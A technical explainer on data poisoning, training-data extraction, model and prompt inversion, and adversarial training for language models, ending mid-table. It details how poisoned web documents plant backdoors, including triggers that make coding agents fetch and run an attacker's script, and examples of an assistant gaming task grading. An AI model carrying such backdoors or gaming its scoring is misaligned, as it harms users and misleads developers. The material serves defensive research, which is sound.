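# Adversarial Training and Security Testing Against Data Poisoning and Model Inversion in Language Models

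## Poisoning, inversion and adversarial training explained

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm compares the model's predictions with a large body of existing writing and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the predictions improve. Data poisoning and model inversion both exploit this dependence on data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model inversion, an attacker uses the trained model to reconstruct information about its training data. With language models, this mostly means training-data extraction, in which the attacker recovers actual training text from the model's outputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by direction,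 with poisoning running from data to model and inversion and extraction from model to data.

Researchers originally developed adversarial training to defend against inputs that an attacker alters, while the model is in use, to make it err. During training, the developer generates attacks against the model and trains it to behave correctly under them. Researchers have since tried to extend the method to poisoning and extraction. Developers combine adversarial training with security testing, in which people or programs attack a model and count how often they succeed.

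### Who can put data into a model

Developers train a modern assistant in stages, and the people who can slip text into the training data differ from one stage to the next. In pretraining, the model learns from raw internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers scrape this text from a wide range of sites and clean it automatically, because nobody can read that much. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists deduplication and quality filtering among the cleaning steps.

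Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into pretraining data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker with a little money can buy one of the listed domains and replace its pages after the list is compiled. If the publisher also supplies a cryptographic hash of each page (a short fingerprint that changes when the page does), the person downloading the data can detect the replacement, but the hash doesn't help if the page was malicious from the start.

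The remaining stages together make up post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. Contractors and volunteers write such pairs, and many developers download ready-made collections, which requires trusting whoever uploaded them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of public datasets on Hugging Face at over 100,000.

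In preference training, a person picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict such choices. A malicious rater can poison this stage by voting for bad answers whenever a chosen phrase occurs. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Outsiders can influence this stage through any prompts they supply and through the scores, since a reward model trained on a dishonest rater's votes favors the same bad answers. For tasks with a checkable result, such as code, developers often use automatic tests instead of the reward model, and whoever writes the tasks and tests can then influence training in the same way.

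Users can also poison a model if it keeps learning after release. Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after releasing it in 2016.

The supplier of a finished model can do more than any of these people, because the supplier controls the parameters and the training procedure as well as the data. Fendley and colleagues call an attack by such a supplier "model poisoning" and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks on the training data alone. The difference matters for defence because a victim of data poisoning still runs the training and can change the procedure.

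### Attacks on behaviour

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what they damage. An integrity violation makes a system depart from its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise gives someone unauthorised access to information, including information about the training data. The traditional computer security term for what a privacy compromise harms is confidentiality, which is more exact here because a leaked document can be secret without being personal. Poisoning mainly harms the integrity of a model's behaviour, while extraction and inversion harm the confidentiality of data and leave the model unchanged.

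Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and developers usually notice the drop in accuracy. A backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature (the trigger), is harder to find. In the first demonstration on deep neural networks, which Fendley and colleagues date to 2017, the attacker digitally added stickers to pictures of stop signs in an image classifier's training data. The trained classifier then misclassified signs with stickers in the way the attacker had chosen, but classified signs without stickers normally. Similarly, a backdoored assistant might refuse dangerous requests unless they contain a certain phrase.

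The attacker picks some training pairs of input *x* and desired output *y*, then applies a trigger function that alters *x* and a label function that replaces *y* with an output of the attacker's choice. A concrete trigger is a fixed edit, such as inserting a rare string. In language models, a trigger can also be a concept, such as a political topic or a type of sentence structure, which leaves a defender no fixed string to search for. Two measurements describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, and it means little without the number of attempts. Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs, which a careful attacker tries to leave unchanged.

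A backdoor attack on a language model can succeed without the attacker having access to the deployed system. If the trigger is a topic, ordinary users will eventually raise it. Backdoor attacks on predictive systems, according to Vassilev and colleagues, require access to both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example when a model learns a single false claim about one company from planted pages.

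### Attacks on confidentiality

A model has memorised a piece of training text if it retains the text and someone can make it reproduce it. Suppose the pretraining data includes a web page with an employee's name, job title and phone number. If the model is given the name and title and continues with the right number, it has memorised that passage. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies email addresses and phone numbers as particularly exposed because of their distinctive format. To measure memorisation, researchers add canaries, which are random strings that occur nowhere else, to the training data and later check how readily the model produces them.

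Training-data extraction attacks exploit a model's memorisation of its training data. *LLM Security* (2025) distinguishes targeted extraction, in which the attacker already has part of a document and prompts for the rest, from untargeted extraction, in which the attacker generates a large amount of text and searches it for training documents. One difficulty with untargeted extraction is that the model also generates plausible but false names and numbers, which the attacker has to tell apart from real ones.

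Membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, helps with that. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) posed this problem for classifiers that the attacker could only query. One of the simplest methods uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever a record's loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss over training examples. Knowing that someone's record was in the data can be harmful in itself. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, it reveals that person's diagnosis.

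The two types of attack can also reinforce each other. Wang and Luan point to experiments in which poisoning a model made membership inference against it easier, so an attacker might corrupt a model's behaviour to help steal data.

### What "model inversion" has come to mean

The term "model inversion" comes from work by Fredrikson and coauthors on a linear model that suggested a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's demographics, medical history and genetic markers. Their attacker knew the dose and every input except one genetic marker. The attacker ran the model with each possible value of that marker and kept the value that best explained the dose, weighted by how common the value was.

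This works only when the missing fact has few possible values. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) got around this limit by using the confidence scores that many services return with their answers. Its attack on small face-recognition neural networks started from a person's name and adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to raise the network's confidence that it showed that person. With the simplest of three networks, skilled online workers could use the recovered image to pick the right person out of a line-up with close to 95% accuracy. The other two networks gave worse images. Rounding the confidence scores drastically weakened the attacks, but the paper did not test attacks adapted to the rounding. The same gap recurs throughout research on defences.

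The recovered face resembled the person but was not a stored photograph. Vassilev and colleagues state that model inversion produces representatives of a class that are semantically similar to the training images, but "cannot directly reconstruct the training data". *The Secret Revealer* (2020) extended such attacks to deep neural networks, which earlier attempts had failed to invert convincingly.

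The term "model inversion" also came to be used inconsistently. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues) uses it for inferring one sensitive attribute of a training record when the attacker knows the record's other attributes, which is close to the warfarin case. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that some papers treat membership inference as a kind of model inversion, while others call inversion "reconstruction". It proposes a new taxonomy because of this confusion.

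The term "inversion" is even looser for language models because they output the same kind of data they were trained on. A face classifier outputs names and scores, so an attacker has to work backwards from them to an approximate picture. A language model outputs text, so it can print a training passage directly, which is called extraction.

Recent papers also use "inversion" for attacks on a different target. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) define language model inversion as recovering hidden prompts from outputs, which is more clearly called prompt inversion. In one of their scenarios, a company runs a web service on a model with confidential instructions. An attacker sends it several questions and feeds the answers to a second model trained to guess the instructions. Their main experiments attack the 7-billion-parameter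 version of Llama 2 Chat. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) likewise lists stealing system prompts separately from reconstructing training data. The distinction matters in practice because a hidden prompt reaches the model at the time of use, so reducing what the model memorised in training does not protect it.

### The adversarial training objective

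The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *x* is an input from the data distribution 𝒟, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the loss. The set 𝒮 contains every change *δ* that the attacker may make to the input, such as all those that shift each pixel by no more than a small amount ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

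A small spam filter can illustrate one step of adversarial training. The filter measures two features of an email, multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1, and adds the results. A positive total means spam. A spam email with features (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8, so the filter catches it. Suppose the spammer can shift each feature by up to ε = 0.3. Lowering the first feature and raising the second by that amount increases the loss most. The features become (0.2, 0.5), the score falls to −0.1, and the email gets through. Adversarial training keeps the label "spam" on this altered email and updates the weights on it. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, the weights move to about 2.10 and −0.74, and the altered email scores 0.05. The same shift is still the spammer's best option, so no permitted change now gets this email past the filter.

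The spammer's move here is the fast gradient sign method, which computes

$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\,y;\,\theta)\big)$$

This step shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear filter, one such step finds the true worst case. Deep networks are not linear, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeats smaller steps and pulls the result back into 𝒮 after each one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggested that gradient-based attackers would not find much worse inputs. Their best classifier of handwritten digits kept over 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their classifier of small colour photographs kept 46%. Both networks were far smaller than current language models.

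If the true worst-case loss is small, no change in 𝒮 can fool the model on that data, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside 𝒮. For text, 𝒮 is hard to define because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Developers instead search over rewritten prompts, or use latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations rather than its input text.

### Why the objective does not fit these attacks

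Data poisoning changes the training distribution 𝒟 before the model exists. The objective takes 𝒟 and its labels as given, and its inner maximum covers only the changes an attacker makes to an input once the model has parameters to attack. If a planted example pairs a trigger with the attacker's preferred answer, the formula treats that answer as the correct *y*. Training then rewards the model for giving that answer, including under small variations of the input. A later search for bad inputs may also miss the backdoor, because a trigger can be a whole phrase or topic, which a search confined to small changes may never reach.

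The formula misses extraction for another reason, which is that extraction does not require the model to give a wrong answer. A model that continues a memorised document word for word has predicted it perfectly, so its loss is close to zero where the leak is worst. An inner search for high loss therefore moves away from the worst leaks.

The NIST taxonomy divides the defences in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among the defences against altered inputs and malicious prompts. They discuss cleaning the data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the finished model as defences against poisoning. Their main recommendation against leaks of training data is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the model. Chen and colleagues make a similar division, with data cleaning for poisoning and adversarial training for malicious prompts.

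A defender can change the adversarial training formula by maximising over poisoned training examples in the inner problem, or by penalising the model for revealing training text. Either change creates a different inner problem. The evidence that gradient methods find near-worst cases came from slightly altered images, so each new version needs its own evidence.

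## How poisoned documents plant a backdoor

A training-time defence against poisoning has to stop text that an attacker puts on a public page from making a deployed model do what the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders can plant such text, and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, calculated that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus typical of those used for pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, cite newer work by Graf and colleagues, who found that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

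Attackers have shorter routes in post-training. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can both let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine (remote code execution). Developers also fine-tune agents on recordings of other agents at work, so an instruction hidden in a web page can reach the training data if a recorded agent obeys it.

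### How the association forms

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The planted text contains no program that runs by itself.

Ordinary next-token training is enough to teach a model the backdoor. Suppose a document has a normal opening, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. The model predicts the random tokens badly, so the loss is high, and the update makes such tokens more likely after similar text. The update also makes random tokens slightly more likely after normal text, but training on billions of clean tokens counteracts that. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the part of the change that depends on it remains and accumulates over many poisoned documents.

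If this explanation is right, adding more clean text should do little to protect a model, because text without the trigger barely affects how the model behaves after the trigger.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

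The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so unpredictable text scores high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

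The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them hold 420,000 tokens. In the largest corpus that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%,$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as large, yet the attack worked no better. In the charts published by Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the smallest model in fact showed the weakest effect from 250 documents. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

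A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. Souly and colleagues resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

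They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the same small number of poisoned examples can backdoor a safety classifier whatever the size of its training set.

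Gibberish is a low-stakes payload, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model without fine-tuning. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, harder to plant. It also argues that needing so few documents helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. One long page may not work as well as 250 separate ones, however, if the backdoor depends on successive training updates.

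### From gibberish to commands

Hu and colleagues studied a more dangerous payload and tracked it through post-training. They built command-line agents, models whose outputs run as commands in a computer's terminal. They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, including about 100 million tokens (0.1%) of poison. All the post-training data was clean. The planted behaviour was to output a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a single memorised command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

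The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The second was a string that occurs naturally in the target's environment. The study used any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might well include in a request. The attack worked equally well on paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and on paths that did not, so the models had learned the general pattern.

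Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and drew 32 samples per prompt. The table gives the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. The third column gives the share of prompts for which at least one sample contained the attacker's command, and the last column gives the share of all samples that did.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 samples | Success per single sample |
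| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-sample figure is relevant to an attacker who gets many chances, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and with many users. The last column shows the risk for a single request from one user, which is about 50% at worst.

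Repeated sampling helps the attacker less than one might expect from these single-sample rates. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per sample, 32 samples would produce at least one success on 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The successes cluster on certain prompts, so a tester who samples one prompt many times can miss a backdoor that a different prompt would expose.

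Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three model sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence for that. Success also varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary string, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ended with success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% in 32 samples.

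The gap between the two triggers has more than one possible cause. The rare-string tests used unrelated shell tasks and excluded any request to download or install something. The ordinary-string tests used setup requests, and one published example explicitly asks for a remote setup script, so a download command already fits what the user wants. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, which shows that the poison is responsible for the command. But some of the 92.7% is probably due to the setup task rather than the path.

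On control prompts, which had no trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. But these prompts were general shell tasks, so they do not show how the ordinary-string agents would respond to a setup request that mentions another company's path.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All the figures in the table come from poisoned documents that state a rule in prose. A document of this kind, such as a changelog, a forum answer or a note on a code change, mentions as an ordinary technical fact that a certain command goes with a certain path or string. It doesn't show anyone carrying out the command.

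In the older method, each document demonstrates the behaviour through an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Special markers separate the speakers, as in real chat training data. An outsider does not know which markers a developer will use, so Hu and colleagues took theirs from 32 formats other than the one their own agents would use.

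Prose worked far better than demonstrations. At 4 billion parameters with the ordinary string, prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in 32 samples, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. Demonstrations succeeded on only 0.1% of single samples. With the rare string, they almost never succeeded.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response pattern, which clean chat training can easily overwrite. A stated rule, they think, works more like background knowledge, which the agent can apply in formats absent from the poisoned data. They took the idea from earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that stated something as fact changed its later behavior. The explanation is plausible, but the prose documents came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so some of the prose documents' advantage may come from variety.

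The gibberish documents in the earlier study were also demonstrations, and they worked without this problem. But that study tested the model on continuing plain text, the same format as the poisoned documents, so the behaviour did not have to carry over to a new format.

The result means the poison is harder to filter out, because prose has no conversation markers to search for. Hu and colleagues also mention work by Bouaziz and coauthors in which the trigger never appeared in the corpus.

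### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Fendley and colleagues use the term "persistence" for how well a poison keeps working through further training, a change of task or a defence. Hu and colleagues measured it after each training stage. For the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary string, the average success rate in 32 samples was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on shell tasks with checkable answers.

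Clean fine-tuning therefore made the backdoor work better. A pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. Once fine-tuning teaches it that format, the planted association can appear in its responses. Testing only the pretrained model would have been misleading, since one of the three runs scored 1.3% before fine-tuning.

The later training stages do not remove the backdoor because their examples do not contain the trigger. Each update changes the model's parameters to lower the loss on those examples. A model that would run the attacker's command on seeing the trigger can have exactly the same loss on trigger-free examples as a model that would not, so training does not directly favor the safe one. It can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because the backdoor shares parameters with other behaviors.

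After planting the language-switch backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The attack initially succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered outputs, and its success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. Deliberately removing a backdoor takes other methods, and adversarial training is one candidate.

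Ordinary capability tests don't reveal the backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Count or proportion

An attacker who had to poison a fixed share of a current pretraining corpus would need far more text than one who needed only a fixed number of documents. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, the size that the NIST taxonomy cites for a large model, 0.1% is 11 billion tokens, whereas the 250 gibberish documents total 420,000 tokens.

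For simple behaviours, the evidence suggests that planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. In their clearest comparison, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and halved or doubled its clean data, and the backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time.

Hu and colleagues' main experiments cannot settle the question for commands. All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, so neither the number nor the share varied. The team also tested smaller doses in the 4-billion-parameter model, using prose poison and a rare string, but trained only one model per dose. The attack succeeded within 32 samples on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%.

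That lowest dose is 500,000 tokens (0.000005 × 100 billion), spread over 2,500 documents. The 1.4% success rate is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, and the single-sample rate of 0.07% is about 22 samples out of 32,000. The effect is tiny but probably real, since the rate was 0% on the same tasks without the trigger.

Half a million tokens of poison is slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. The amount an attacker needs must therefore depend heavily on the behaviour and on the training that follows. The command attack failed completely in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents. But their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about an eighth as much text as 250 documents from the gibberish attack.

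Three of the single runs, all with a rare string, kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000 while the model and its corpus grew together. The model with 0.6 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens reached 0.6% in 32 samples. The model with 1.7 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, and the model with 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%. These results should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, or fall steadily if only their share of the corpus mattered. The results fit neither pattern, but with one run each, chance could explain a lot of the difference.

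For now, the percentage of training data that is poisoned looks like the wrong measure of how hard it is to plant a simple behaviour in a large model. The figure of 250 documents applies to making a model produce gibberish, and nobody has found the equivalent figure for commands that have to survive post-training.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a poison hardly works until someone adds clean data. This is unexpected whether one counts poisoned documents or measures their percentage, since adding clean data leaves the count unchanged and lowers the percentage. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

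In their first experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from outputs that show no sign of it if it starts from the same parameters as the model that wrote them, an effect called subliminal learning. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

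Extra training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German.

The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of small tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that the model ties the bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it, which is called inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 of these examples and then asked it general questions under the same instruction. A second language model classified 6.7% of the answers as misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning.

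In another training set of the same size, 80% of the examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant instruction. The misaligned share rose to 15.7%, so fewer than 200 poisoned examples did more harm than 970 had done. Under the normal instruction, the misaligned share stayed at 4.5%. These figures average the worst point in each of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate what a developer would see at the end of training.

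Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. It has two inputs, one for the training task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger, such as the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so either could account for the German answers. The regression penalises large weights, and the task can fit the data with a smaller weight because it takes up much more of the text than a single name. The model therefore links German to the task, and an unrelated question gets an English answer even if it mentions Michael. Clean examples contain the task without the German, so adding them leaves the name as the only explanation.

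The mathematics is short. Let *u* be the weight on the task and *v* the weight on the trigger, with *n*ₚ poisoned examples and *n*꜀ clean examples of the same task. The regression minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2,$$

where *a* and *c* are the strengths of the penalties and *a* is much smaller than *c*. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where the weights should add up to 1. The clean examples add to the cost of *u* because they contain the task but not the trait. Setting both derivatives to zero gives *n*ₚ(1 − *u* − *v*) = (*a* + *n*꜀)*u* = *cv*, and therefore

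$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}.$$

This *v* is the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out on its own. Clarke and colleagues illustrate it with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *v* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples, the last term in the denominator shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and *v* rises to about 0.76. This is close to the experiment's 72.0%, but the constants are only illustrative, so the match does not test the theory.

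For clean data that only partly resembles the poison, they multiply *n*꜀ by a similarity between 0 and 1, so completely unrelated data has no effect. The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. In the misalignment test, the rate was 9.7% when they replaced the clean examples with general instructions and 6.0% when they used mathematical word problems instead. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero.

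The regression doesn't explain some of the results. A large enough poison can work without any clean data, as 50,000 lists did in Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google. The German effect also disappeared when the team used a simpler training algorithm. The team worked only with small models, mostly by fine-tuning a limited set of added parameters, and did not test pretraining.

The same explanation may fit the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues. They paired every poisoned example with a clean contrasting one, in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. They then increased the amount of unrelated harmless data a hundredfold, which would change very little in the regression. In pretraining, the web probably already contains the contrasting examples an attacker needs.

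A developer who vets a downloaded dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could easily miss a backdoor. In the misalignment test, that check would have shown 6.7% against a baseline of 4.3%, a difference that is easy to dismiss as noise. The backdoor would have appeared only after the developer mixed the dataset with good data.

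## Training against simulated poisons

A developer who cannot pick the poisoned examples out of a dataset can still try to make training insensitive to them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training for this purpose. At every training step, the algorithm poisons some of the data and trains the model to behave correctly anyway. It was tested on an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, so its value for language models depends on how well it carries over to text.

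### The attacker's problem and the defender's

The algorithm mainly defends against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the trained classifier to mislabel one particular photograph, called the target. Suppose the target is a picture of a bird and the attacker wants it labeled "dog". The attacker doesn't change the target, but slightly alters the pixels of some training images of dogs. Those images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the data would find nothing wrong.

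Let *x*ₚ be the altered images, *x*ₜ the target and *y*ₐ the wrong label. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x_p}\; L\big(x_t,\,y_a;\,\theta(x_p)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta(x_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

This is a two-level problem. The right-hand part is ordinary training on the whole dataset, including the altered images, and the left-hand part is the attacker's search for alterations that make training go wrong. Evaluating each candidate set of alterations exactly would require retraining the network, so attackers use approximations.

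The strongest approximation that Geiping and colleagues tested is gradient matching. Let *g*ₚ be the gradient of the loss on the altered dogs with their correct labels, and *g*ₜ the gradient of the loss on the bird with the label "dog". A training step of size *η* on the dogs moves the parameters by −*ηg*ₚ, which changes the loss on the mislabelled bird by about

$$-\eta\; g_t\cdot g_p.$$

If the two gradients point the same way, this number is negative, and each training step on dogs also makes the network more likely to label this bird a dog. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels until the gradients align.

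A defender who knew the target and the alterations could simply undo them. Since the defender knows neither, Geiping and colleagues average over randomly drawn targets:

$$\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\,y_a)}\Bigl[\min_{x_p} L\big(x_t,\,y_a;\,\theta(x_p+\Delta)\big)\Bigr]$$

Δ is the defender's change to the training data, within a permitted set 𝒮. The inner minimum is the best poison for each target, and the outer maximum makes the wrong label as unlikely as possible under that poison. The inner attacker alters the training data, whereas in the original objective of Mądry and colleagues it alters an input to the model. Because the defender also alters the training data, it can reuse any known method of crafting poisons.

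### One step of the algorithm

Geiping and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images. In their main setting, each image has a 75% chance of going into the poison group, so about 96 images land there and the other 32 or so serve as stand-in targets. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It gives all the stand-in targets the same wrong label, the one that occurs most often in the poison group.
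2. It alters the pixels of the poison group with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the network towards that wrong label.
3. It puts the two groups back together with their original labels and updates the network on all 128 images.

Only the poison-crafting step uses the wrong label. The update step trains the network on images built to mislead it about the targets, together with the targets and their true labels. Lowering the loss on the true label replaces the outer maximization.

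The defender uses only five attack steps, compared with roughly 250 for a real attacker. But the defender can attack the network in its current state, while a real attacker has to craft poisons on a substitute network and hope they work on the victim's.

Geiping and colleagues also compared how defended and undefended networks represent the images internally. In an undefended network, one family of attacks moves the poisons close to the target without changing their labels, which causes the network to misclassify the target. The defended network instead assigned poisons near the target to the target's class, as if they were mislabelled pictures of it.

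### Results on small photographs

The tests used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could usually alter 1% of the training images, by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. For most attacks, Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with a new target and a newly trained network.

The table shows the attack success rates. "From scratch" means the victim trained the whole network on poisoned data, and "transfer" means the victim retrained only its last layer. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs place poisons around the target in the network's internal representation. The hidden-trigger attack plants a backdoor with images that do not visibly contain the trigger patch. Its figures are averages over 1,000 patched test images per trial.

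| Attack | Training | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
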